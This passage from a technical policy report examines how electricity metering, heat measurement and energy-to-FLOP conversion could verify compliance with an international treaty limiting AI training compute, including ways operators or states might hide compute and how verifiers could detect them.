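| Proposed Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT power | 770 | 15 days |
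| Chinese reporting by large energy users | 9.3 MW average | 6,000 | 2 days |
| US large-load registry | 50 MW | 32,000 | 9 hours |

None of the power thresholds is close to the treaty's limit. The EU and EIA thresholds are low enough to cover the sites with most of the world's AI chips, but they would not stop someone from splitting a forbidden cluster among smaller buildings.

### Why a statistical agency can't just pass on the data

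EIA would publish its survey results only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. An agency that collects answers under this law with a promise of confidentiality may use them only for statistics, unless the respondent consents to another use. The law expressly treats regulation and law enforcement as non-statistical purposes, and checking a company's compliance with a treaty would almost certainly count as one of these. An official who knowingly gave a verifier the figures for a named site could go to prison for up to five years.

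Companies answer more candidly when nobody can use the answers against them, so a survey that doubled as a treaty inspection would probably produce worse statistics. The EU similarly publishes only totals for each country and for the Union as a whole.

Totals are little help in catching a violation. A secret 100 MW site running continuously would add only about 0.3% to the 256 TWh a year estimated for all US data centers. The amended Form 861 might reveal more, because EIA publishes that form's data for each utility. If EIA published data center sales the same way, the figure for a small utility with one data center would in effect be that site's consumption.

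A treaty would therefore need its own declaration, with its own legal basis. The declaration could use the statistical agencies' definitions so that companies don't have to measure everything twice. Companies could also consent to share their survey answers, but a cheating company would have no reason to agree.

A treaty body would also face confidentiality problems, especially over hourly readings. A cryptographic commitment, which Harack and colleagues describe, could help. Each day, the site would run its readings through a one-way function that turns them into a short string of characters, and send only the string to the verifier. The site should add random characters to the readings first, or the verifier could guess them by trying likely values. Later, the verifier would choose a few days and the site would reveal the readings for those days. If anyone had changed the readings, they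 would no longer produce the same string.

The method protects most of the data and prevents a company from rewriting its records after a question comes up, but it can't show that the original readings were true. To check that, the verifier needs the utility's readings for the same days, and it will find a false reading only if it happens to check that day. If a site falsified one day in a 90-day quarter and the verifier checked nine days at random, it would have a one in ten chance of picking the false day.

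### A declaration for a 100 MW site

An example campus draws a steady 100 MW at the meter. It has a PUE of 1.2 and about 64,000 H100s, each using 1.3 kW including its share of the server's power. Its declaration for a 30-day month might look like this, with invented sizes for the grid connection, generators and battery.

| Item | Declared figure | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One campus behind one substation | Utility |
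| Connected capacity | 110 MW | Utility |
| Peak hourly demand | 100 MW | Utility |
| Energy from the grid | 72,000 MWh | Utility |
| Hourly readings | 720 values of about 100 MW | Utility, if its meter stores them |
| Self-generation | 120 MW of diesel generators, 0 MWh produced | Fuel supplier |
| Storage | 25 MWh battery, holding 20 MWh at the start and end | Nobody |
| Energy reaching the computers | 60,000 MWh | Nobody |
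| Working AI chips | 64,000 H100s | Chip maker and distributors |
| Broken AI chips | 0 | Nobody |

The figures are consistent. Over 720 hours, 72,000 MWh is an average of 100 MW, and 60,000 MWh is 83.3 MW. The declared chips need 83.2 MW. The remaining 0.1 MW looks like a rounding difference, but it could power about 100 more H100s, six times the number the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

A company has the most to gain from falsifying the figure for energy reaching the computers. If the true PUE were 1.15, the company could declare it as 1.2 simply by rounding. The computers would receive 87 MW, which is 3.6 MW more than declared and enough to run about 2,800 undeclared H100s. At 50% utilisation, these would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days, and the utility's records would still be correct.

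A company would need the utility's help to hide more than this. A state could make the utility's and the fuel supplier's records agree with the declaration, but the chip maker's sales records would be harder to change if the chips came from abroad.

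## Metering a declared site and testing the readings

The model site's utility can confirm how much electricity enters the campus, but nobody outside the company records how much reaches the computers. To check that figure, a verifier needs meters inside the site. Meters closer to the computers measure the computing more directly, but the verifier needs more of them, and they reveal more about the owner's business.

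### Where to put the meters

Baker and colleagues consider measuring electricity use at levels from the whole data center down to the single chip. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole site, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract what everything except the AI chips uses, which adds error. A sensor on each AI chip would avoid this problem, but it might require redesigning the server to add a component between each chip and its power supply.

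The table compares five positions at the model site, assuming eight H100s to a server, four servers to a rack and ten racks to a distribution unit. The accuracy class is the largest error allowed at full load, in percent.

| Position | Meters needed | Accuracy class | Missing from the reading | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission substation | 1 or 2 | 0.2 | Self-generation | Very low |
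| Revenue meter | 1 or 2 | 0.2 | Self-generation | Low, since the utility has the data already |
| Distribution unit | 200 | 0.5 | Cooling and upstream losses | Medium, since it shows when groups of racks are busy |
| Rack | 2,000 | 0.5 | As above, plus equipment in other racks | High |
| Chip | 64,000 | No billing class | Everything except the AI chips | Very high |

A meter at the transmission substation is the hardest for the site's owner to reach, but it may also record electricity used by other customers on the same line. Sensors could instead measure power at the chips themselves, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that making enough of them for the world's AI chips could take from many months to a couple of years.

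Metering the distribution units is probably the best compromise. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the unit that feeds each server to count the hours its chips are active. Meters there would also stop the company from hiding 3.6 MW by rounding its PUE, because the verifier would no longer need the PUE to calculate the power reaching the computers. A 0.5% error in that power is about 0.4 MW. But these meters miss any computer on another circuit, such as a circuit meant for cooling, so the verifier still needs the site total.

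The readings have to be continuous or hard to anticipate. Otherwise the owner could slow the chips down just before each measurement. Baker and colleagues propose either measuring so often that slowing the chips each time becomes impractical or measuring at random times.

### How accurate a revenue meter is

ANSI, the American standards institute, defines three classes of high-accuracy electricity meter: 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A class 0.2 meter is accurate to within 0.2% at full load. IEC (2020), an international standard, has similar classes for meters connected through transformers, while IEC (2003) covers the coarser classes 1 and 2. The manufacturer Eaton lists a branch-circuit monitor, for circuits inside a building, at class 0.5. The 2020 IEC standard applies only to alternating current, so it would not cover rack meters at the newer AI sites that distribute direct current.

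The current and voltage at a large site are too high for a meter to take directly, so instrument transformers first scale them down, which adds error that the meter's class doesn't cover. Alberta's grid operator, in AESO's *Section 503.17 Revenue Metering System* (2025), requires class 0.2 for meters and 0.3 for their transformers at any metering point of about 1 MW or more. NYISO's *Revenue Metering Requirements Manual*, from New York's grid operator, also calls for 0.3 or better for both current and voltage transformers.

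If the three errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.47%

For the model site, which uses 72,000 MWh a month, the combined error is about 340 MWh, or an average of 0.47 MW. If all three errors were at their limits in the same direction, the total would be 0.8%. Utilities increasingly use more accurate class 0.15 transformers, according to the training slides *Transformer Rated Metering 101* (Wood, 2025). With a class 0.1 meter, these would halve the combined error.

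Installation mistakes can cause far larger errors. Wood's list includes current transformers mounted backwards, transformers with short-circuited windings, and the wrong setting on transformers with two ratios. On a balanced three-phase supply, a backwards current transformer on one phase cancels out the reading from another, so the meter records only a third of the energy. Even a large error therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

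Routine tests may not find such faults. TESCO Metering's *Electric Meter and Transformer Testing in an AMI World* (2018) points out that US rules require tests of meters but not of instrument transformers. Alberta requires an on-site test every two years for loads above 20 MW, but the meter's owner must report the result only if the error reaches 3%, which would be 3 MW at the model site. The owner also has 30 days to restore a failed metering system. These rules are adequate for billing, where the parties can agree on an estimate and correct it later. A treaty would need every test result and a second meter that keeps recording when the first one fails.

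### An energy balance for the model site

Suppose the verifier has access to the revenue meter and to meters on all the main circuits inside the site. The residual is the energy that remains unexplained:

Residual = grid energy + self-generation − sub-meters − losses − increase in battery charge

The table shows a possible 30-day month. The division of the energy outside the computers is invented.

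| Item | Energy (MWh) | Possible error (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid energy | 72,000 | 340 |
| Self-generation | 0 | 0 |
| Computing equipment | 60,000 | 300 |
| Cooling | 8,400 | 42 |
| Offices, lighting and security | 600 | 3 |
| Calculated losses in transformers, cables and backup equipment | 2,200 | 220 |
| Increase in battery charge | 0 | Negligible |
| **Residual** | **800** | **530** |

The sub-meters may all be the same model and err in the same direction, in which case their errors add up to 345 MWh. Combining this with the other two errors, as for the revenue meter, gives about 530 MWh. If the 200 distribution meters erred independently, their combined error would fall from 300 MWh to about 21 MWh, which is a good reason to buy them from several manufacturers. NYISO similarly advises that a backup meter differ from the primary meter in type and manufacturer.

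The verifier could use the IAEA's settings of a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection to decide when to ask questions. If 530 MWh represents two standard deviations, the alarm should go off at a residual of about 440 MWh. The smallest hidden load with a 90% chance of detection would be about 770 MWh a month. The 800 MWh in the example is well above the alarm level and equals an average of 1.1 MW, enough for about 850 H100s.

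The next step is to see how the residual changes with the site's load. An error in the revenue meter is roughly proportional to the load, so it should halve when the load halves. Losses in a transformer's copper windings are proportional to the square of the current, so they fall to a quarter. Losses in its iron core depend on the voltage and hardly change. If the residual stays at 1.1 MW when the declared computers slow down, the likely explanations are a hidden load or an underestimate of the core losses. The transformers' factory test certificates can help distinguish between the two.

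The battery's effect on the energy balance is negligible over a month but not over an hour. If it releases 10 MWh in one hour, the grid meter records only 90 MWh while the site uses 100. A verifier who checks the balance hourly therefore needs to meter the battery too.

Undeclared chips can go undetected even when the meter readings balance exactly, if the chips draw their power through a declared meter. Suppose the declared H100s average only 70% of their full power, or 58 MW. Undeclared chips could then use another 25 MW before the distribution meters exceeded the figure expected from the inventory, so someone also has to count the chips in the racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this comparison of expected and actual draw "power accounting", and warns that it is difficult at sites with a mixture of chips.

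### Checking the electricity against the heat

Since the computers' electricity ends up as heat, the verifier can measure the same energy a second time in the cooling system. For a water loop, the heat is:

Heat (watts) = 4,200 × flow (kg per second) × temperature rise (kelvins)

*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses this factor of 4,200 in its model of AI racks. Suppose water removes 70 MW of the model site's heat and air removes the rest. If the water warms by 10 K, the flow must be about 1,670 kg per second. If the verifier measures that flow but a temperature rise of 11 K, the water is removing 77 MW. The extra 7 MW could come from 5,400 undeclared H100s.

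The heat balance doesn't depend on where the electricity came from. A hidden cable or generator could bypass every electricity meter, but the chips it powered would still warm the coolant. The IAEA's account of remote monitoring describes a precedent at research reactors, where a monitor can measure coolant flow and heat extraction to calculate how much plutonium the reactor produces.

The method is less precise than a good electricity meter. At a temperature rise of 10 K, an error of 0.1 K in the temperature difference is 1%, or 0.7 MW, and a 1% error in the flow adds another 0.7 MW. A larger rise reduces the percentage error from temperature. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulated rises of 10 to 41 K, and at 41 K an error of 0.1 K is only about 0.2%. The simulated temperatures stayed within 0.03 K of the reference values, which suggests the calculation itself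 is not the main difficulty.

Measuring all the heat is harder. The EnergyPlus comparison left out the electricity used by chillers, pumps and fans, and the heat that escapes into the room's air. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) models air and liquid cooling separately for the same reason, and a verifier would have to measure both. Sites cooled entirely by outside air, such as New Carlisle, have no water loop to measure.

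*iDataCool* (2013) describes a three-rack cluster whose operators logged its electricity use and the temperature of the water going in and out. The temperature rise shrank somewhat as the water got hotter, because heat escaped through the imperfect insulation. The heat in the water should therefore be a little less than the electricity used, so a reading above the metered electricity is much more suspicious than one below it.

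### How false readings come to light

Utilities have plenty of experience with false readings because some customers steal electricity. *EnThM* (2026) cites estimates that theft can reach 30% of use in developing countries and costs the US industry up to $6 billion a year. According to *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (2025), thieves mainly tamper with the meter so it records too little, or take electricity from the grid before it reaches the meter.

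The usual check for electricity theft is a second meter farther upstream, where the thief can't reach it. If the upstream meter records more than the sum of the customers' meters and the line losses, someone on that line is using unrecorded electricity. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) compares such observer meters with customers' smart meters. It also cites a 2012 notice about smart meters altered to steal electricity and a 2013 report on China's first solved case of high-tech electricity theft involving smart meters.

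At the model site, the utility's substation meter could play this role. If it recorded 72,000 MWh and the revenue meter only 65,000, the difference would be far too large to be measurement error. The comparison works whether someone altered the revenue meter or ran a cable around it, as long as the cable starts downstream of the substation meter.

Other methods look for unusual patterns. *EnThM* compares each customer's consumption with its running average, which can reveal a sudden drop when theft begins. This comparison would be less useful for a data center that had falsified its readings from the first day, because there would be no accurate readings to compare with.

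A treaty violator also has a different motive from an electricity thief. A thief wants a lower bill, so the utility loses money and has a reason to investigate. A company hiding a training run might willingly pay for every megawatt-hour if it were billed to a neighboring warehouse. The utility's accounts would then balance, and it would have no reason to investigate. The verifier therefore has to check where each feed goes as well as how much electricity it carries.

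Even so, a company would find it hard to falsify a utility's readings for long. New York's rules let all parties affected by a meter attend its calibration and obtain the records. If an audit raises suspicions of manipulation, the grid operator passes the case to its market monitoring unit. In Alberta, the meter's owner must keep the data for at least eight years. A company that bribed one technician would still risk being caught by the next test or by anyone else with a copy of the readings.

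### When the state controls the utility

These protections fail if a state has the grid operator, the regulator and the utility all report the same false number. To hide 20 MW at the model site, the state would have to remove 14,400 MWh a month from the site's account and record it elsewhere. On a grid with an average load of 10,000 MW, that is 0.2% of the total, small enough to attribute to line losses or spread over thousands of other customers.

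AI treaty proposals have not fully dealt with this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats well-resourced states as the main threat. But Koopmanschap and Barten list utility cooperation as a requirement for monitoring power consumption and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Neighbouring countries' grid operators are one source of data that the state doesn't control. In early 2018, they noticed a power shortfall about the size of the model site's demand. *How a Mysterious Case of ‘Missing Energy’ Caused Europe’s Clocks to Run* (Meyer, 2018) describes the shortfall, which was on a 50 Hz grid shared by 25 countries. When consumption on such a grid exceeds generation, the generators slow slightly and the frequency falls. Clocks that keep time by the grid's frequency fell almost six minutes behind between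 mid-January and early March.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the problem to Kosovo and Serbia, and Swissgrid (2018), the Swiss operator, also located the shortfall there. ENTSO-E's *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018) put the missing energy at 113 GWh, an average of 94 MW over about 50 days.

Responsibility remained in dispute after the region was found. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU TSOs measures kick off amid fresh frequency deviations in CE power* reports that Serbia's grid operator accused Kosovo's of taking electricity it had not contracted for. Kosovo's operator blamed the north of Kosovo, where about 40,000 Serbs refused to pay the Kosovo authorities for electricity. The deviation returned that July, and ANSA's *Again delays for Europe clocks due to Serbia-Kosovo dispute* (2018) quotes ENTSO-E as saying the underlying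 dispute was still unresolved.

The case was also easier to detect than a secret data center would be. The frequency fell because nobody was generating the missing electricity. If a state built a 100 MW data center and generated another 100 MW to supply it, the frequency would stay the same. Neighbours can measure the electricity that crosses the border, but a state could understate its generation and consumption by the same amount without changing that measurement. Neighbours' data is therefore useful mainly for catching false claims about imports and exports.

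A verifier checking a state therefore needs its own meters at the site. Baker and colleagues would put them in tamper-evident packaging, which shows whether anyone has opened it, and add cameras. Tamper-proof packaging would be better but is much harder to make. The state will worry that the devices could spy on it, so Baker and colleagues would borrow two practices from the IAEA. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could open a random sample of the devices to look for unauthorized functions. The two sides could also each install a meter on every main feed, under joint seals, and investigate whenever the readings differ by more than the meters' accuracy classes allow.

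Even a perfect meter measures only the power in the cable it is attached to, so inspectors also have to check the cabling. Baker and colleagues mention hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators as things to look for. The *Metering Protocol Appendices* of CAISO, California's grid operator, already require drawings that show all the wiring, connections and devices in a metering circuit. A treaty could require similar drawings for the whole site. Inspectors would have to come back, because the owner could add a cable after the first visit. PNNL, a US national laboratory, recommends similar measures for research reactors, including continued checks of a reactor's design and short-notice or unannounced inspections.

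The most direct way to find a hidden power feed is to disconnect the declared feeds and see what keeps running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a similar check for data centers that are supposed to be shut down, using the site's power draw, knowledge of its backup generators and possibly thermal imaging. At a working site, the owner would also have to disconnect the batteries and generators, or they would take over the load. A one-hour test every quarter would use about 0.05% of the site's computing time, plus the time to restart the machines.

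## Turning metered energy into an estimate of compute

Once the verifier has checked the meters and the cabling, it knows how many megawatt-hours the model site used. The treaty's limits are in FLOP, so the verifier also needs a conversion factor, the number of FLOP it assumes the site performs for each kilowatt-hour that comes in. This factor can easily be several times too high or too low, while a good revenue meter is accurate to a fraction of a percent.

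### The calculation for the model site

At a steady 100 MW, the model site uses 216 GWh in 90 days (2,160 hours). Dividing by its power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 gives 180 GWh for its 64,000 H100s, which draw 1.3 kW each.

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At a utilisation of 40%, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, so the site's total is:

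64,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about twice what Ostrovsky gives for a recent training run at the frontier. Dividing it by 216 million kWh gives 9.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per kWh. The number of chips cancels out, so the verifier can calculate the factor without knowing the size of the site:

Conversion factor = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ (kW per chip × PUE)

The chip's peak efficiency provides another way to estimate the same figure. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100's peak at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt, or 5.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kWh. About 45% of the model site's power reaches the AI chips, which run at 40% of their peak speed. Multiplying the peak efficiency by these two percentages gives 9.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per kWh used by the site.

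At this conversion factor, the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 1,090 MWh. The model site uses that much in 11 hours. A load of only 0.5 MW would use it in 90 days.

### How much the factor depends on the chip and the program

Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt-hour. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) divides each chip's rated power by its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. That gives 14.14 joules per trillion FLOP for Nvidia's P100 of 2016, 1.28 for the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 for the B200 of 2024. The H100 needs about 0.71 by the same measure. If the model site switched to B200s and drew 2.1 watts at its boundary for each watt at the chip, its factor would rise to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kWh. The 2.1 is Epoch AI's ratio for a recent rack design, 1.74, multiplied by the PUE.

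Shorter numbers raise the factor further. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A B200 can also use 4-bit numbers, which would make the factor four times as high as with 16-bit numbers.

Utilisation makes the biggest difference to the estimate. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the programmers have matched the two. Chips can still use power when utilisation is low. Epoch AI points out that inference is often limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, so the arithmetic units sit idle while the memory keeps using power.

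The table shows the factor for five combinations, in FLOP per kWh, with the model site's 90-day total in the last column.

| Chip and number format | 1% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 90% utilisation | 90-day total, 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, 8-bit | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 9.0 × 10²⁶ |
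| B200, 16-bit | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ to 7.6 × 10²⁶ |
| B200, 8-bit | 7.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| B200, 4-bit | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁷ |

The highest factor is about 600 times the lowest. The figures for 1% are probably a little too low, because a chip doing almost no arithmetic draws less than its full power, but this barely changes the range.

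A verifier who knows something about the site can make a much better estimate. Baker and colleagues describe a utilisation of around 50% as common in training. Suppose the verifier knows only that the site trains models on H100s or B200s, with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, at a utilisation between 30% and 60%. The factor then lies between 6.9 × 10¹⁷ and 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kWh, still a sevenfold range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) proposes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a general figure for 2026, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per kWh. That falls within the range but is four times the figure for the model site's H100s.

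### A limit in megawatt-hours would loosen every year

Because chips keep becoming more efficient, a fixed limit in megawatt-hours would permit more computing each year. Estimates of the yearly increase vary. Epoch AI's overview, updated in November 2026, gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year for leading chips, but it also gives a doubling time for efficiency of about 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year. Its 2024 estimate paired 40% a year with a doubling time of two years, and those figures are consistent. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older Epoch AI paper, found a doubling time of three years for machine-learning chips, or 26% a year.

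*To Store or To Regenerate?* finds that the energy per operation falls by 31% a year with 16-bit numbers, so a joule supports 45% more operations each year. With the shortest numbers each chip supports, the energy falls by 42% a year, so a joule supports 72% more. That faster rate probably can't last, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains are gone.

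Suppose a treaty set the energy limit at 1,090 MWh, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP at the model site. After five years, the same limit would permit 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if chip efficiency rose by 29% a year, or 5.4 × 10²⁴ if it rose by 40%. To keep permitting only 10²⁴ FLOP, the parties would have to lower the energy limit to about 300 or 200 MWh, respectively. If chip efficiency rose by 40% a year and the parties also offset the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, they would have to lower the limit to about 60 MWh after only two years.

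A single limit in megawatt-hours would also favor owners of more efficient chips. With 16-bit numbers, an A100 does about a third as much computing per megawatt-hour as a B200. Developers keep using old chips for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A country with less efficient chips would have good reason to object to such a limit. It would be better to write the limit in FLOP and let a technical body set the conversion factor for each chip.

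### What a verifier can conclude from a reading

The safest conclusion to draw from electricity data is that a site without power did no computing, so a shutdown is the easiest thing to verify with this data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two kinds of shutdown. The owner can disconnect the whole data center from its main and backup supplies, or unplug only the AI chips and leave the rest running. Cameras or inspectors can confirm that the AI chips are unplugged, for example if they are stacked on a table instead of installed in racks. Disconnecting everything would do harm if other servers in the building held a hospital's records, which is another reason to house AI chips separately.

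Unplugged chips are much better evidence than idle ones. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on how recently it had been busy. For 64,000 such chips, that is between 4.0 and 6.2 MW. A verifier who accepted any reading in this range could miss 2.1 MW of hidden load, enough for about 1,600 H100s. A site with its AI chips unplugged still needs some power for lights and security. The verifier should account for whatever load remains, because 0.5 MW of hidden load is enough to reach the ban threshold in 90 days.

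When a site does have power, the metered energy sets an upper limit on its compute. To calculate that limit, the verifier multiplies the energy by the efficiency of the best available chip at full speed, assuming that no energy goes to cooling or other equipment. With B200s running 4-bit arithmetic, the model site could do at most 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP on its 216 GWh, 35 times the estimate of 2 × 10²⁶.

This upper bound is too high to be very informative about a 100 MW site, but an upper bound can show that a small site stayed below the limit. At the same efficiency, reaching the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP takes at least 31 MWh, an average of 14 kW over 90 days, so any site that used less stayed below it. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same would be true of any site that averaged less than 1.4 MW over the same period.

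The ceiling is reliable only if the verifier knows which chip is most efficient, and that isn't always the newest or most famous one. In 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's in-house MTIA at 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt, 1.5 times the H100's figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips don't always do more computation per joule than the earlier Blackwell chips, such as the B200, because power per chip rose from about 1 kW to between 1.8 and 2.3 kW. A state with a secret, more efficient chip could exceed the ceiling without the verifier knowing.

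A point estimate such as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires the most information. Besides the energy, the verifier has to know which chips used it, what number format they computed in, and their utilisation. Electricity meters can't supply any of this. The chip inventory identifies the chips, and the number format and utilisation depend on the workload.

### Two ways to account for a site's compute

Baker and colleagues propose several ways to compare a site's total compute with what its declared workloads explain. Two of them, which they call Options A and B, use electricity very differently. (Option C matches the pattern of the load to the declared work.)

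Option A measures compute in chip-hours. Power meters show when chips are active, but the verifier doesn't convert energy into operations. It calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

Chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

The utilisation in this formula should be the highest a good engineer could achieve. If the verifier assumed 40% and the company reached 50%, the company would finish its declared work early and could use the remaining time for secret work.

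But assuming high utilization can make an honest company appear to have unexplained compute. The model site has 138 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose it declares its full 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, performed at 40% utilization, and the verifier assumes 50%. The declaration explains only 111 million chip-hours. The remaining 28 million could have performed another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the verifier can't ignore them. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters achieve in practice, and helping companies to reach it. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology to a rival, though the company receiving it could pay.

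The verifier also needs the chip's true peak speed, which a manufacturer in the same country as the data center might understate. To check, the verifier could compare the chip with known ones, or take a sample apart layer by layer and scan it.

Option B does convert energy into operations. Baker and colleagues add up power multiplied by efficiency over the whole period:

Total operations = ∫ P(t) × η(M(t)) dt

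P is the power in watts, and η is the number of operations per joule. M stands for whatever the verifier measures to estimate η, such as the chips' temperature, age and active hours. At the model site, P and η are constant, so the integral is 10⁸ watts × 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, which again gives 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In practice, η varies with the program and the chip's clock speed. Operations per second increase in proportion to the clock speed, but power increases faster, so a chip can do more operations per joule at a lower clock speed. The weather also affects η. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. At the model site, 1% of the 90-day total is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the ban threshold.

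One way to estimate η is to assume that the owner runs each chip as fast as its power supply and cooling allow. Some owners have legitimate reasons not to, such as replying faster to each user, which lowers total output. The verifier may therefore get several possible totals for compute, one for each kind of work the chip could have been doing.

Baker and colleagues describe how a company could abuse such a menu of possible workloads. Suppose one server could have done either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of B, and another either 200 of A or 100 of B. The company could claim 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, while doing 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. They propose rejecting any claim if assigning the same workloads differently across the servers would have produced more operations.

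### Operations a chip does twice

Option B has a further complication because chips repeat some operations during training. Training reuses many intermediate results, but storing them takes memory, so developers often have the chip discard some and recalculate them later. Model FLOP count each necessary operation once, while hardware FLOP include the repeats. The repeats also use electricity, so Option B measures hardware FLOP, while a developer is likely to declare model FLOP.

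In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a company declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference could come from honest recalculation or from a secret run five times the ban threshold. If the verifier allows 1.5 hardware FLOP per model FLOP, a company that avoids recalculation could use the allowance to hide other work. If the verifier allows only one hardware FLOP per model FLOP, companies have to stop recalculating, which Baker and colleagues expect to make training substantially less efficient.

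For the same reason, applying the strictest versions of Options A and B to training together is inconsistent. Option A assumes that the company trains as efficiently as possible, which usually involves some recalculation, while Option B assumes that it recalculates nothing. Inference doesn't normally repeat operations, so Option B suits it better. Treaty drafters also have to specify which kind of FLOP their limit counts.

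### How much computing a power reading can miss

Kimpson and colleagues tested how well power measurements can limit hidden work by running the same basic calculation on an A100 in 60 different ways. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. Most of this variation came from the number format, which alone changed the energy about 13-fold. With 16-bit numbers throughout, the energy per operation still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some data makes more of the chip's transistors switch than other data.

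They used these measurements to calculate the most hidden work that a power reading couldn't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work really took place in the declared 16-bit format. The limit was 116% of capacity, which can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. This is a theoretical maximum, but in a test they fitted hidden work worth 41% of capacity into a run whose total energy would have raised no alarm.

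More information lowers the limit considerably:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Declared work ran in 16-bit format | 116% |
| As above, and hidden work is also 16-bit | 66% |
| Verifier reruns declared work on its own chips and knows the original clock speed | 34% |
| As above, and hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads they measured | 7.1% |
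| As above, with a narrower range for the chip's background power | 5.9% |

The last three rows depend on knowing the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for determining it is ready to use. If the clock speed is unknown, rerunning the work hardly helps, and the limit stays at about 100%. Even 5.9%, if it applied to the model site, would be 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or 29 times the ban threshold.

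These percentages are for one chip model, and Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chip's own counter. A meter outside the server would also record cooling and conversion losses, which would raise the limit. Kimpson and colleagues haven't worked out how to extend the calculation to a whole facility.

Their results suggest a way to combine electricity with Option A. If the declared work needs a chip's entire capacity, the chip can do no hidden work, whatever the energy per operation. A verifier who can show that declared work filled nearly all the chip-hours can therefore limit the possible hidden work much more tightly than one who relies on energy alone.

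### Comparing expected and actual power

Power accounting, which compares a site's expected and actual draw, avoids the conversion to FLOP, but it can miss undeclared chips that run on power the declared chips leave unused. If the model site's 64,000 H100s average only 75% of full power, the site has 25 MW of slack, enough for about 16,000 undeclared H100s at 1.56 kW each, including cooling. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, these would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days and 5 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, so this much slack is ordinary.

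The verifier could look for undeclared chips by comparing the meter readings with the site's job records for each hour. If the records show that half the declared chips were idle on a Sunday but the site still drew 100 MW, the owner would need to explain why, though a careful cheater would falsify the job records too. Asking the owner to run all the declared chips at full power for an hour wouldn't rule out undeclared chips, because the owner could switch them off first.

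The expected figure is also uncertain. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites an average of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kW per chip. Using 1.275 kW instead of 1.3 kW would lower the expected IT load at the model site by 1.6 MW, the draw of more than 1,200 H100s.

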